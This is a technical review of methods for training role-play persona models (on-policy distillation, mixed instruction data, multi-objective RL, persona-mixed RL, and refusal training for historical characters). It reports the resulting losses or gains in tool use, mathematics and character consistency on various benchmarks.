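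The KuaiRP team used their persona model, after SFT and RL, as the teacher. The student was the original Qwen3-8B, with its tool use intact. For each token yₜ that the student writes after the text sₜ, the reward is

rₜ = log ν(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where ν is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. If the student opens a sailor's reply with "Certainly" with probability 0.4, and the teacher would do so with probability 0.01, the reward is ln(0.01/0.4), or −3.7, and training makes that opening less likely. An "Aye" to which the student gives 0.05 and the teacher 0.5 earns +2.3. Where the two models agree the reward is zero, so the student changes little. Averaged over the student's own choices, the reward equals −KL(student‖teacher).

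The first stage, one pass with this reward, restored the overall tool-use score to 24.83. The student also took on the teacher's style, and its score for varied wording on the wider role-play benchmark rose from 80.91 to 95.96. It did not inherit the teacher's inability to make several tool calls at once.

KuaiRP's experiment shows that developers can give a model a persona while avoiding the loss of general ability. The model that ends up with good tool use is a fresh copy of the starting model, which acquired the persona through a gentler training method. The paper concludes that the loss is reversible, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it didn't restore tool use in the model that had lost it.

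The lower learning rate may also have helped prevent forgetting. Distillation ran at 0.000001, a tenth of the rate for SFT, and Joshi and colleagues found that lowering the rate alone prevented much of the forgetting in their experiments. Running SFT at the lower rate would show how much of the protection came from distillation itself.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that lost tool use can return. The researchers studied a mathematics model built on Qwen3-32B and then trained on 1.8 million examples of formal proofs. Its accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark had fallen from 89.4 percent to almost zero. They trained it further on only 100 examples, in which it searched a library of theorems, and its accuracy on general function calls rose to 83.8 percent. The examples contained no general-purpose functions, so the skill must have survived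 in some form. A studio with a damaged Marta could try similar training before starting again from the original model.

### Facts the student never writes

The first distillation stage raised the world-knowledge score only from 1.90 to 9.52, compared with 38.10 after SFT. All the knowledge scores are whole multiples of 1/210, which suggests that the test had 210 questions. If so, the student went from 4 correct answers to 20, compared with 80 after SFT.

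The reason is that the student is rewarded only for text it writes. Suppose the capital of the game's world has an invented name. When a player asks for it, the teacher gives that name a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.00001. If the student wrote the name, it would earn a large reward of ln(0.9/0.00001), or 11.4. But it would write the name about once in 100,000 attempts, and in this stage it wrote only one reply per prompt. Training could penalize the wrong names it wrote, but the student would not learn from this which name was right.

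The second stage therefore used a different loss. The student still wrote the replies, but at each position the software compared the two models' probabilities for the teacher's 64 most likely tokens:

loss at t = Σ ν(v | sₜ) [log ν(v | sₜ) − log π(v | sₜ)].

If it included every token in the vocabulary, this would be KL(teacher‖student), the reverse of the direction in the first stage. The capital's name now contributes 0.9 × 11.4, or about 10.3, whether or not the student writes it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of related methods, shows that the slope of the full loss with respect to the student's raw score for a token is proportional to π(v) − ν(v). For the name, this difference is almost −0.9, so every pass raises its probability.

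This loss has a much stronger effect on the student. When the KuaiRP team used it alone, the model learned facts but overfitted, and its role-play got worse. They therefore made two passes over only the dialogues about the game's world. The knowledge score rose to 32.86, or 69 correct answers, and tool use stayed at about 24.8. This is close to the SFT result, but even after SFT the model could not answer six in ten questions about its own world. Developers of a game whose plot depends on such facts would probably still need to put them in the prompt.

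### Discounting text that has drifted

The second stage has a weakness of its own. If the student names the wrong capital in its first sentence, the teacher has to score the rest of a reply that it would never have begun. Its probabilities there may be poor guidance. The team's answer, cumulative-divergence decay, gives less weight to tokens that come after large disagreements:

wₜ = max(0.05, exp(−0.1 · Dₜ)),

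where Dₜ is the sum of the losses at all earlier positions in the reply. The software then divides the weights by their average.

The capital's name keeps its full weight because Dₜ counts only the tokens before it. The 10.3 it adds to Dₜ multiplies the weight of later tokens by exp(−1.03), or 0.36. The weight reaches its floor of 0.05 when Dₜ is about 30. Because Dₜ is a sum, small disagreements also add up. A hundred tokens with a loss of 0.1 each reduce the weight to 0.37, even though the student may never have made a serious mistake. Short game dialogue limits this effect, but it could matter for a character who tells long stories.

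KuaiRP reports that the gain in knowledge was limited without the decay, and that with it knowledge approached the level after SFT. The scores do not support this for the 8-billion-weight model, which got 32.86 both with and without the decay. The 4-billion-weight model rose from 17.14 without the decay to 20.00 with it, compared with 26.67 after SFT. That rise is six more correct answers out of 210, which could easily be chance.

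The evidence that the decay helps the model stay in character is somewhat better. Over five runs with characters from the trained world, the larger model's average consistency score was 92.08 with the decay and 90.02 without it, and the smaller model's was 86.79 with it and 85.92 without. The standard deviation fell from 2.10 to 1.45 for the larger model but rose from 1.71 to 2.52 for the smaller one, so these figures support the team's claim that the decay made results more stable only for the larger model.

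### How the lab scored its characters

These consistency scores come from *TRACE Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same Kuaishou lab. Each of its 200 cases has a character profile and a fixed checklist, and the checklists total 5,498 items. One character is Mateo Vilar, an accounting director at the port of Barcelona, whose cousin wants him to release a shipment now and deal with the tax later. The checklist requires him, among other things, to notice a discrepancy in the accounts and to offer a legal alternative without granting the favor.

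A language model plays the cousin. It can see the checklist and steers the conversation towards items it has not yet tested, without revealing that this is a test. It then marks each item as passed or failed. A single violation fails an item, even if the character behaves correctly afterwards. Character consistency is the share of items passed.

Steering matters because ordinary conversation leaves much of a character untested. Zhang and colleagues checked 95 published role-play transcripts of 102 messages each and found that they covered 73.74 percent of the checklist items. Steered conversations with the same characters covered 99.91 percent in at most 65 messages. The model's marks are also fairly reliable, matching the majority verdict of seven human annotators on 93 percent of 600 items.

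This measure can show how far KuaiRP's training carried over to characters outside its own world. The table gives character consistency before training and after the second distillation stage with decay.

| Model | Characters from the trained world | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.14 → 92.08 | 85.30 → 86.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.09 → 86.79 | 75.25 → 83.20 |

The smaller model improved both on characters from the trained world and on the full benchmark. The larger one gained seven points on those characters but only 0.77 on the full benchmark, so most of what it learned about staying in character did not transfer. That 0.77-point gain is also small compared with the effect of changing how the model is questioned. When Zhang and colleagues revised the simulated user's tactics to exploit failures they had already seen, plain Qwen3-8B's consistency fell from 85.44 to 75.63 on the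 same checklists.

The benchmark's overall score favors KuaiRP more. It weights character consistency at 45 percent, language quality at 25, reply length at 15, varied wording at 10 and memory at 5. Applying these weights to the KuaiRP team's results gives about 89.7 for the starting model, which had an extra instruction to keep its replies short, and 91.2 for the final one. M2-HER, a commercial role-play model, scores 91.0. But varied wording accounts for 1.4 of KuaiRP's 1.5-point gain, and the RL reward had scored varied wording by nearly the same rule, so the lab's models had in effect been trained for that part of the test.

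Neither the reward nor the checklist measures whether a character is fun to talk to, and the KuaiRP team acknowledges that being fun may matter more to players than accuracy.

### A company assistant, with the roles reversed

Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation in the other direction. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. It also started with Qwen3-8B and tested each version on questions about the documents and on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

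| Version | Document questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own replies to general prompts. Mixing them in prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of chat data kept instruction following at 85 percent. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot. In a separate test, even SFT on only a model's own replies lowered its score, as it had in *Retaining by Doing*.

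In the last step, the fine-tuned model was the student and the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher. The student answered general chat prompts unrelated to the company, and the teacher scored its tokens. Instruction following recovered almost completely. The document score also rose by five points, although this step involved no documents. Perhaps the student had already learned the documents' content but had become worse at answering questions about it.

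This arrangement avoids KuaiRP's problem with facts because the student has already learned them by SFT. The teacher only has to restore habits that the student still shows some of the time, and the gentler reward can reinforce such habits. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5's training ends with a similar distillation pass, in which an earlier version of the model restores abilities that later stages weakened.

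For a persona model, though, the original teacher has the same drawback as replay text in the Assistant's manner, which is that Marta may recover her arithmetic but lose her voice. KuaiRP's direction has the opposite risk because its teacher has the right voice but damaged skills.

### Wider tests, smaller recoveries

KuaiRP's evidence on general ability consists mainly of function calls. Another Kuaishou team, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), tested a role-play model much more broadly in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on dialogues between characters from books, then tried to restore the general ability it had lost by training a copy of it with two teachers. The original Qwen3 model scored the copy's replies to general prompts, and the role-play model scored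 the copy's in-character replies.

| Version | Nine general tests, average | Creative writing alone | Role-play average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.39 | 65.8 | 30.92 |
| After role-play SFT | 30.88 | 4.2 | 41.08 |
| Ordinary two-teacher distillation | 43.78 | 13.7 | 42.86 |
| The team's improved version | 49.07 | 33.3 | 45.00 |

Ordinary distillation recovered a little over half of the average loss. The researchers found that the two teachers usually pushed the weights in conflicting directions, so adding their signals cancelled part of each. Their improved version alternates three steps with the general teacher and one with the role-play teacher, and concentrates on replies where teacher and student disagree most. This version recovered about four fifths of the average loss.

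Creative writing remained at about half its original score, the largest loss of all, which is odd given that the model was trained on fiction. The role-play dialogues may have taught it a narrow way of writing that it then applied to every creative request. This result doesn't contradict KuaiRP's figures, because the KuaiRP student started undamaged. But a full recovery on function calls does not guarantee one on other skills, and KuaiRP's final models have not been evaluated on these nine tests.

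### When the teacher is the same model

The KuaiRP team repeated their experiments on the newer Qwen3.5-9B and did not see comparable gains. The model was already very consistent in character before they trained it. They suspect it had too little left to learn from their dialogues, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, and they plan to explore on-policy self-distillation instead.

In that method, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution or an error message, so no stronger model is needed. A studio could give the teacher copy of Marta a full account of the ship and its crew, and train the student copy to answer the same way without the account.

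Researchers disagree about whether this protects old skills. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced one version of the method, found that the method balanced gains on a coding task against forgetting better than GRPO, the RL algorithm that KuaiRP used. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 32.71 to 56.42, compared with 44.67 for GRPO, but the score had fallen to 34.38 by the end of the sequence. The tool-use score ended at 9.93, down from 48.90 in the starting model. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category.

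A teacher that changed along with the student did even worse. When Wang and colleagues moved the teacher's weights 5 percent of the way towards the student's at each step, the model collapsed during the third task and its scores stayed near zero. Noise in the student's replies passed into the teacher, which then reinforced it at every token.

One paper tested a single task and the other tested four in a row, which may account for much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also give a reason to expect forgetting even though the student writes its own replies. A teacher that has seen one solution favors its wording and format over equally correct alternatives. The student therefore moves further from its starting point than the task requires, as the copying model did in the earlier example.

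KuaiRP's teacher is a separate model with fixed weights, so the runaway loop should not arise, but the problem of repeated training still could. A game that adds a new region every few months would need a new round of distillation each time, and the KuaiRP results cover only one round.

Wang and colleagues found that self-distillation on a single subject mostly improved tasks very similar to the training data and tasks very unlike it, and did the most harm to tasks in between. After mathematics training, for example, scores on graduate-level science questions fell from 62.94 to 58.72. Many of the questions players ask a ship's cook, such as the one about beef for twenty men, also fall in this middle range, and a test set of pure galley talk and pure arithmetic would not include them.

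## Four role-play training methods checked for lost or transferred ability

Role-play SFT halved KuaiRP's tool-use score and cut the average general-test score of the model tested by Chen, Ou and colleagues by about two fifths. Four other studies tested their models outside the training data and mostly found gains or small losses. Two measured general skills such as mathematics after role-play training, and one measured only whether better role-play carried over to other role-play tests. The fourth trained a model on mathematics and checked whether it could still role-play.

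### Role-play data mixed with ordinary instructions

In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a training set in which characters have to follow instructions as well as talk. They used GPT-4o to expand one-sentence descriptions of people into 10,200 full profiles, each describing how the character speaks and the limits of what they know. They then used software to match every profile with the most and least relevant questions in a large collection of questions and passages. For Evan Brightcode, a web developer, the most relevant question is about what a full-stack developer is, and the least relevant is about which foods raise the blood-platelet count.

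The examples teach a character to answer questions close to its domain in its own voice and to admit when the passage has no answer. If a question is far from its domain, the character either declines or warns that the question is outside its expertise and tries anyway. Other examples add rules, such as a word limit or a system instruction that forbids an answer the character could otherwise give.

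Lu and colleagues expected such uniform data to cause forgetting, so they mixed in other data. Of the 80,000 SFT examples, 40,000 are general instructions, 24,000 are their own and 16,000 come from RoleBench, an existing role-play set. Half of the 28,000 preference pairs for DPO are also general. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both base models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with one pass of SFT and then one of DPO.

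The team then ran nine general benchmarks. Five require the model to write its answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), IFEval (instruction following) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). The other four are multiple-choice. Lu and colleagues conclude that all the role-play models they compared kept their general abilities, except Peach-9B-Roleplay, a public model whose average score fell by 2.46 points. The table shows each model's change from its starting model, in points.

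| Benchmark | Llama after SFT | Qwen after SFT | Peach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +7.2 | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| MATH | −5.0 | −4.1 | −11.6 |
| GPQA | +7.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| IFEval | +25.4 | +4.6 | +7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | −1.4 | −2.7 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice) | −4.0 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| PiQA (multiple-choice) | +0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| MUSR (multiple-choice) | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple-choice) | +6.5 | −1.2 | −5.5 |
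| Average | +4.1 | −0.3 | −2.5 |

The team's conclusion is somewhat generous. More than two thirds of Llama's total gain came from IFEval, and almost any instruction training would improve a base model's IFEval score. Scores on competition mathematics fell in all three models. Qwen's average fell slightly after SFT, but DPO then raised it to 0.8 points above where it started. CharacterGLM-6B is also listed as having kept its abilities, but its starting model scored 24 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four answers would get 25, so it had little ability to lose.

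These changes don't show one drawback of starting from a base model. After both stages of training, the Llama model scored 58.5 on GSM8K and 13.5 on MATH, while Meta's instruction-following version of the same model scored 77.4 and 34.1. The role-play model never had Meta's training, so it did not forget those skills, but a studio that built Marta this way would still get a cook who is worse at math. Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B, a public role-play model built on Meta's version, kept most of this math ability, scoring 71.7 and 33.4.

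The comparison also includes no model trained only on the role-play data. The general examples may well have prevented heavier losses, as replay did in other experiments, but these results cannot show how much they helped.

### Does better acting carry over?

Lu and colleagues also tested their models on interview questions from *Character-LLM*, which they had not used in training. On single questions, their Qwen model scored 6.53 after DPO, compared with 6.25 for the standard instruction-following Qwen. Both Llama versions scored 6.52. In longer interviews, the differences were below 0.1 for both families. Compared with ordinary instruction training, their training therefore helped Qwen a little and left Llama about the same. Their models also did well on RoleBench, but their training data included RoleBench examples.

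PersonaGym offers a more detailed test. It has 200 personas, 150 settings and 10,000 questions, and a model judge gives each reply from 1 to 5 on one of five dimensions:

- Expected action: whether the model chooses what the persona would sensibly do in a situation.
- Action justification: whether it explains an action in a way that fits the persona.
- Linguistic habits: whether its tone, vocabulary and phrasing suit the persona.
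- Persona consistency: whether it stays true to the persona's attributes under direct questioning.
- Toxicity control: whether it responds acceptably to provocation on sensitive subjects connected with the persona.

Researchers use different judges and questions with PersonaGym, so its scores are comparable only within a single study.

Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaArena*, used it to test whether practice in simulated scenes improves acting elsewhere. They drew 1,000 personas from blog posts and had language models play them in everyday situations, such as a dancer at a barber's wondering whether to cut off her long hair. Three model judges scored the performances. The 50 best provided 1,228 example replies for SFT, and pairs of better and worse performances provided 665 preference pairs for DPO.

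Qwen3-8B scored 3.66 on PersonaGym before training, 3.88 after SFT and 4.09 after DPO, while the much stronger GPT-4.1 scored 4.28. Linguistic habits improved most, from 3.13 to 3.75, and toxicity control stayed at about 4.9. On RoleBench, where a GPT-4 model picked the winning replies, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 0.0 percent to 28.6 percent after SFT and 37.1 percent after DPO, compared with 34.3 percent for GPT-4.1.

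These percentages match 10, 13 and 12 wins out of 35, so the lead over GPT-4.1 may be a single comparison. Both tests also used personas from PersonaArena's own collection, so the kind of question was new to the models but the kind of character was familiar. Neither test measured whether the models had become worse at arithmetic or programming.

### Rewarding several qualities at once

SFT can make a character sound like the source of its training examples. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 19-year-old farmer and fitness enthusiast recommending exercises for a camping trip. After SFT, the model answered with a numbered list under bold headings, which the researchers attribute to overfitting GPT-4o's style. After further training with RL, the farmer began "Dude, I'm all about stayin' active" and gave his advice in ordinary speech. One example is weak evidence,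 but Qwen3-8B's score on RoleMRC's measure of style also rose, from 0.33 out of 1 after SFT to 0.69 after the RL stage.

MOA (multi-objective alignment) uses GPT-4o to score every reply on basic conversation, knowledge that fits the persona, and style. These aims can conflict. For example, a long bulleted answer tends to score well on knowledge but badly on style. A simple average would give the same reward to replies with scores of (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), although only the first and third are useful for training style.

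The method therefore gives more weight to whichever quality is improving faster than expected. For each quality d, software fits a straight line to its recent average scores and takes the difference u between the current average and the line's prediction. The weights are

w_d = exp(βu_d) / Σ exp(βu_j),

where a larger β makes the weights more unequal. Suppose style is 0.10 above its trend and the other two qualities are exactly on theirs. With β = 10, style gets a weight of 0.58 and the others get 0.21 each.

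The software then trains only on the largest group of replies that rank in the same order by style score and by weighted total. Suppose four of Marta's replies score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for style, and their weighted totals are 0.60, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.88. The first reply has the worst style but the second-best total, perhaps because it is accurate but dull. The other three rank in the same order on both measures, so the software keeps them and ignores the first.

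In training, the model also writes out the character's thoughts before each reply, and one reply in every group of 16 comes from GPT-4o. With all these parts, Qwen3-8B's PersonaGym average rose from 4.58 after SFT to 4.75, while ordinary RL lowered it to 4.34. The gain may partly come from training for the test, since GPT-4o judged replies in both training and PersonaGym, and its instructions for scoring style describe PersonaGym's linguistic-habits task. When Claude judged instead, the trained model tied with GPT-4o at 4.66.

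Liao and colleagues also tested general ability on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and GSM8K. They report that the model retained its general ability, with especially solid results on GSM8K. They consider strong mathematics and coding usually unnecessary for the products they have in mind, such as companions and customer-service bots.

Another of their experiments shows that RL can damage a skill if the reward leaves it out. RoleMRC tests whether a character obeys a system instruction that overrides the user's request. The Qwen model scored 0.88 on this test after SFT. Its score fell to 0.35 after further RL with the style score alone, but reached 0.93 with all three scores and the full method. The full method did not preserve this skill in every model. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's style score from 0.35 to 0.99, but the model's score for obeying the overriding instruction fell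 from 0.95 to 0.81. A studio might accept that tradeoff for a comic sailor, but probably not for a character whose system instructions include safety rules.

### One question, sixteen personas

Acting is the skill at risk in *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026), because the training data there is mathematics. The researchers put 500 competition questions, a set called MATH500, to models under 16 personas, including a mathematician, a carpenter, a kindergartener and someone "dumb and lazy". They summarize the results with a persona stability score:

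stability = accuracy under the worst persona / accuracy under the best persona.

A stability score of 1 means the persona makes no difference to accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 46.0 percent of the questions correctly under its best persona and 28.6 percent under its worst, which gives a stability score of about 0.62.

The team then trained this model on GSM8K in several ways. In the table, accuracy and stability are measured on MATH500, and the last column shows persona consistency on PersonaGym.

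| Training | Average accuracy | Worst persona | Stability | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 28.6 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 34.6 | 30.3 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| SFT on solutions rewritten in character | 37.4 | 24.8 | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RL without personas | 46.8 | 34.0 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RL with mixed personas | 47.1 | 41.0 | 0.818 | 3.41 |

The stability score can rise when a model gets worse. SFT on worked solutions raised it to 0.805, mainly by lowering accuracy under the model's better personas. On very hard tests the score can be misleadingly low, because a single persona with no correct answers brings it to zero. Oh and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the worst, best and average accuracy.

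RL without personas made the model more accurate and somewhat less consistent in character. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so if a childlike manner often leads to mistakes, training makes that manner less likely. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which also underlies DPO, gives the size of the effect. If a persona starts with accuracy μ and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, its accuracy after ideal training is

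kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ), with k = exp(1/β).

When k = 10, a professor who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.91, and a child who starts at 0.2 reaches 0.71. The child-to-professor ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.79 because the weaker persona gains more.

This calculation assumes that training includes the persona. RL without personas improves the model's usual way of answering, but a persona prompt can then make it answer in a way that wasn't trained. To fix this, the team puts a persona drawn at random from a set of 25 before each training question and leaves the reward unchanged. The set includes a grandmother, a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter, but none of the 16 personas used for testing.

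One question asks for the distance between two points, which is 3√13. Before training, the model playing a kindergartener replied that the teacher had only taught numbers 1 to 10. After RL without personas, it reached √117 and said that this could not be simplified. After training with mixed personas, it gave the right answer and explained that a friend who was good at math had shown how to simplify it. The first reply counts as a failure in the stability score, but a studio that wants a believable five-year-old might prefer it.

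The evidence that role-play improved is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. All the persona-consistency scores are multiples of 1/32, which is consistent with two judges each rating 16 personas. If so, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a loss of only four points in total across 32 ratings. The score for linguistic habits fell further, from 2.44 to 2.13, and mixing personas brought it back to 2.44. Oh and colleagues note that their theory does not cover role-play, where the right reply depends on the persona.

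Some of the benefit carried over to programming, which none of the training covered. On easy programming problems, average accuracy rose from 25.4 to 26.4 percent with either form of RL but fell to 22.5 percent after SFT on worked solutions. Stability fell from 0.741 to 0.721 with ordinary RL and rose to 0.767 with mixed personas. On AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics contest, ordinary RL scored 5.8 percent and mixed-persona RL scored 3.8 percent, a difference of only about half a problem out of 30.

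### Why these models lost less

A low learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. KuaiRP and RoleMRC both used SFT on all the weights at a rate of 0.00001, and only KuaiRP reported a collapse. But KuaiRP made two passes through role-play dialogues, while RoleMRC made one pass through a mixture that was half general instructions. KuaiRP also started with a model that could already use tools, so the model had more ability to lose. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

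The other two studies that measured mathematics used RL as their main training stage, which usually changes a model less than SFT does. The choice of example replies may matter just as much. When Oh and colleagues used GSM8K's own worked solutions for SFT, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.5 to 75.8 percent. With solutions written by a larger Llama model, it rose to 86.6 percent, probably because the larger model's way of working was closer to the smaller one's. Even with these solutions, persona consistency fell from 3.19 to 2.72.

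The choice of tests may also have hidden some losses. In a multiple-choice test, software often just compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In the RoleMRC table, MMLU scores fell by at most 4.0 points, while scores in competition mathematics, which requires written working, fell by 4.1 to 11.6. IFEval asks for some letters, stories and other long texts, but checks only whether they obey formal instructions, such as a minimum length, not how well they are written. None of the general benchmarks in these studies involves function calls, so a Marta with KuaiRP's tool-use fault could do well on all of them.

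## Beethoven and the Python question: training a character to refuse what it cannot know

Developers usually want fine-tuning to preserve a model's existing abilities. For a character from another century, such as Beethoven, they also want the model to hide some of them.

### From a biography to a set of scenes

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. Each model began as LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 read the character's Wikipedia page in pieces and proposed scenes that were likely to have happened, such as young Beethoven's harsh music lessons with his father. It then expanded each scene into a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. The scripts averaged about 1,600 scenes and 750,000 words per character, and each model was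 trained for ten passes on its own character's scenes.

These scenes taught the model what Beethoven knew but not what he didn't know. When an interviewer asked how to write quicksort, a sorting algorithm, in Python, the model trained only on these scenes explained the algorithm.

The researchers therefore added protective scenes, in which a stranger tries to get the character to discuss people he never knew or things that did not exist in the character's time. The character is bewildered and shows no knowledge of them. Each character had fewer than 100 of these scenes, which made up at most about 6 percent of an average training set. After training with these scenes, Beethoven replied that he did not understand the quicksort question and asked for an explanation.

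Shao and colleagues tested the characters with 857 single questions and 450 longer interviews, in which ChatGPT pressed for details if the character dodged a question. GPT-3.5 rated the replies from 1 to 7 on five measures: memory of the character's life, values, personality, avoidance of knowledge the character would not have, and stability over a long conversation. The trained characters scored higher than two assistants built on the same LLaMA model on every measure except values, and performed about as well as ChatGPT.

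These scores measure the whole method, so the main evidence for the protective scenes themselves is the Python example. Shao and colleagues conclude that the scenes did not interfere with the character's other abilities, but their interviews tested acting, not skills such as arithmetic. ChatGPT, working only from a written description of Beethoven, also declined the Python question, then compared sorting a list to arranging the notes in a piece of music.

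### The same program in Chinese

*RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Beethoven model trained to refuse what Beethoven could not know responded to other questions. It still declined to write quicksort when asked in English, but it wrote the program when asked in Chinese. It also readily explained plate tectonics, a twentieth-century theory. When asked about the "Immortal Beloved" to whom Beethoven addressed a famous letter, it named two women whom some people believe she was, as a historian might, although Beethoven himself would have known who she was.

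The researchers attribute these failures to query sparsity, meaning that the training questions cover only a small part of what users ask. The Beethoven model had learned to decline questions about computers in English, but the protective scenes did not require it to learn the general rule that Beethoven knows nothing discovered after his death.

The other cause, called role-query conflict, is that the model has to play the character while responding to a question that assumes something incompatible with that character. For example, when a user asked what Beethoven thought of electronic music's influence on classical composition, the model playing him praised electronic music's innovative sounds.

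To test for both problems, Tang and colleagues took 50 English-language characters and their questions from an existing test set, then created harder questions in four ways:

- Unfamiliar subjects: GPT-4 chose ten subjects from a list of twenty, such as cooking, economics and physics, and wrote a question on each that the character should find difficult.
- Another language: GPT-4 translated existing questions into Chinese.
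- Gaps in the biography: GPT-4 read the character's Wikipedia page and wrote five questions about details that people easily overlook.
- Mismatched characters: software replaced the character's description with that of a similar character, so that the questions no longer fitted.

The mismatched characters create role-query conflicts, and the other three methods target query sparsity. In one conflict, the Hongwu Emperor, who founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368, has to discuss his goals as chairperson of the Organisation of African Unity in 1963. The researchers also replaced names with codes, such as "3ff" for the emperor, so that models would benefit less from training data about famous characters.

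The finished set has 1,013 questions. The published scores combine all four types, so they don't show whether a change of language causes more trouble than a change of subject.

### Refusals from 3,902 characters

One remedy for sparse questions is to train on many more of them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, with a method called DITTO. They collected 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and Wikidata and paired them at random. A language model then wrote questions that one character could answer but the other could not, because of the other's era, occupation or age. For instance, Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* gets a question about the cartoon *Family Guy*.

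The same model answered the questions with the character's full profile in its prompt. For SFT, the researchers removed the profile and left only a short introduction, so the model had to rely on what it already knew about the character. Training the model on its own replies may also limit how much it changes.

The researchers tested DITTO on 100 new characters. People marked which questions were beyond each character's knowledge, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model declined to answer them. The table shows accuracy before and after training for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model.

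| Model size (weights) | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| 14 billion | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| 72 billion | 0.68 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.73 |

These results complicate Tang and colleagues' explanation for Beethoven's Chinese program, which is that the training data lacked Chinese refusals. DITTO's data included 3,184 characters in Chinese, yet accuracy improved much less in Chinese than in English at every size, and Chinese accuracy fell in the 7-billion-weight model. That fall may be chance, since the Chinese test had only 47 characters with about five questions each, but chance is a less likely explanation for the smaller gains at all four sizes. Adding some Korean refusals to Marta's training data might not make her refuse as reliably in Korean as in English.

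The DITTO researchers also trained each model on examples written by each of the others. Stronger models learned to sound like the character even from a weak model's examples. Correct refusals depended more on how much the model being trained had already learned. That makes sense, because a model can't identify a question about 1963 as beyond the emperor's knowledge unless it has learned when he lived.

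### Checking a reply before the user sees it

RoleFact needs no training. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, have the model draft a reply using the character's profile and relevant passages from the script. The model then splits the draft into separate claims and checks each against those passages. If the passages do not support a claim, the model has to judge several times whether it fits the story. The claim survives if

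k / m ≥ 0.6,

where m is the number of checks and k is the number of times the model judges that the claim fits. With ten checks, for example, a claim needs at least six positive results. Finally, the model rewrites the reply without the claims that failed.

On questions designed to draw a character into another story, RoleFact raised the share of GPT-3.5's claims that were correct from 0.61 to 0.72, while the number of correct claims per reply fell only from 3.8 to 3.7. A stricter version, which removed everything the retrieved passages did not support, raised the share only to 0.65 and left 2.8 correct claims per reply.

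The method relies heavily on the model's own memory of the story. When the researchers hid the names in the prompts, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.56. A model has no such memory of an invented character like Marta, so the studio would have to supply a thorough script for the software to search.

### What refusing costs

Tang and colleagues tested all these methods on their 1,013 questions, using four measures. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that a model judge labels inconsistent with the character. Fit to the character is how often the judge picks the right character from four options after reading the reply, and fit to the question is how often it picks the right question. Story coherence is a rating from 1 to 5.

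| Model | Hallucination rate | Fit to question | Fit to character | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 3.45 |
| Character-LLM, no protective training | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 3.61 |
| With protective training | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 3.19 |
| DITTO | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 3.22 |
| RoleFact | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 4.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 3.91 |

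The researchers rebuilt Character-LLM, DITTO and RoleFact on Llama-3-8B. Protective training lowered the hallucination rate only from 0.57 to 0.54, a difference of about 30 questions that could be due to chance. The answers' fit to the question fell from 0.79 to 0.75, and story coherence fell from 3.61 to 3.19. DITTO and RoleFact prevented many more hallucinations than protective training, but their stories were about as incoherent.

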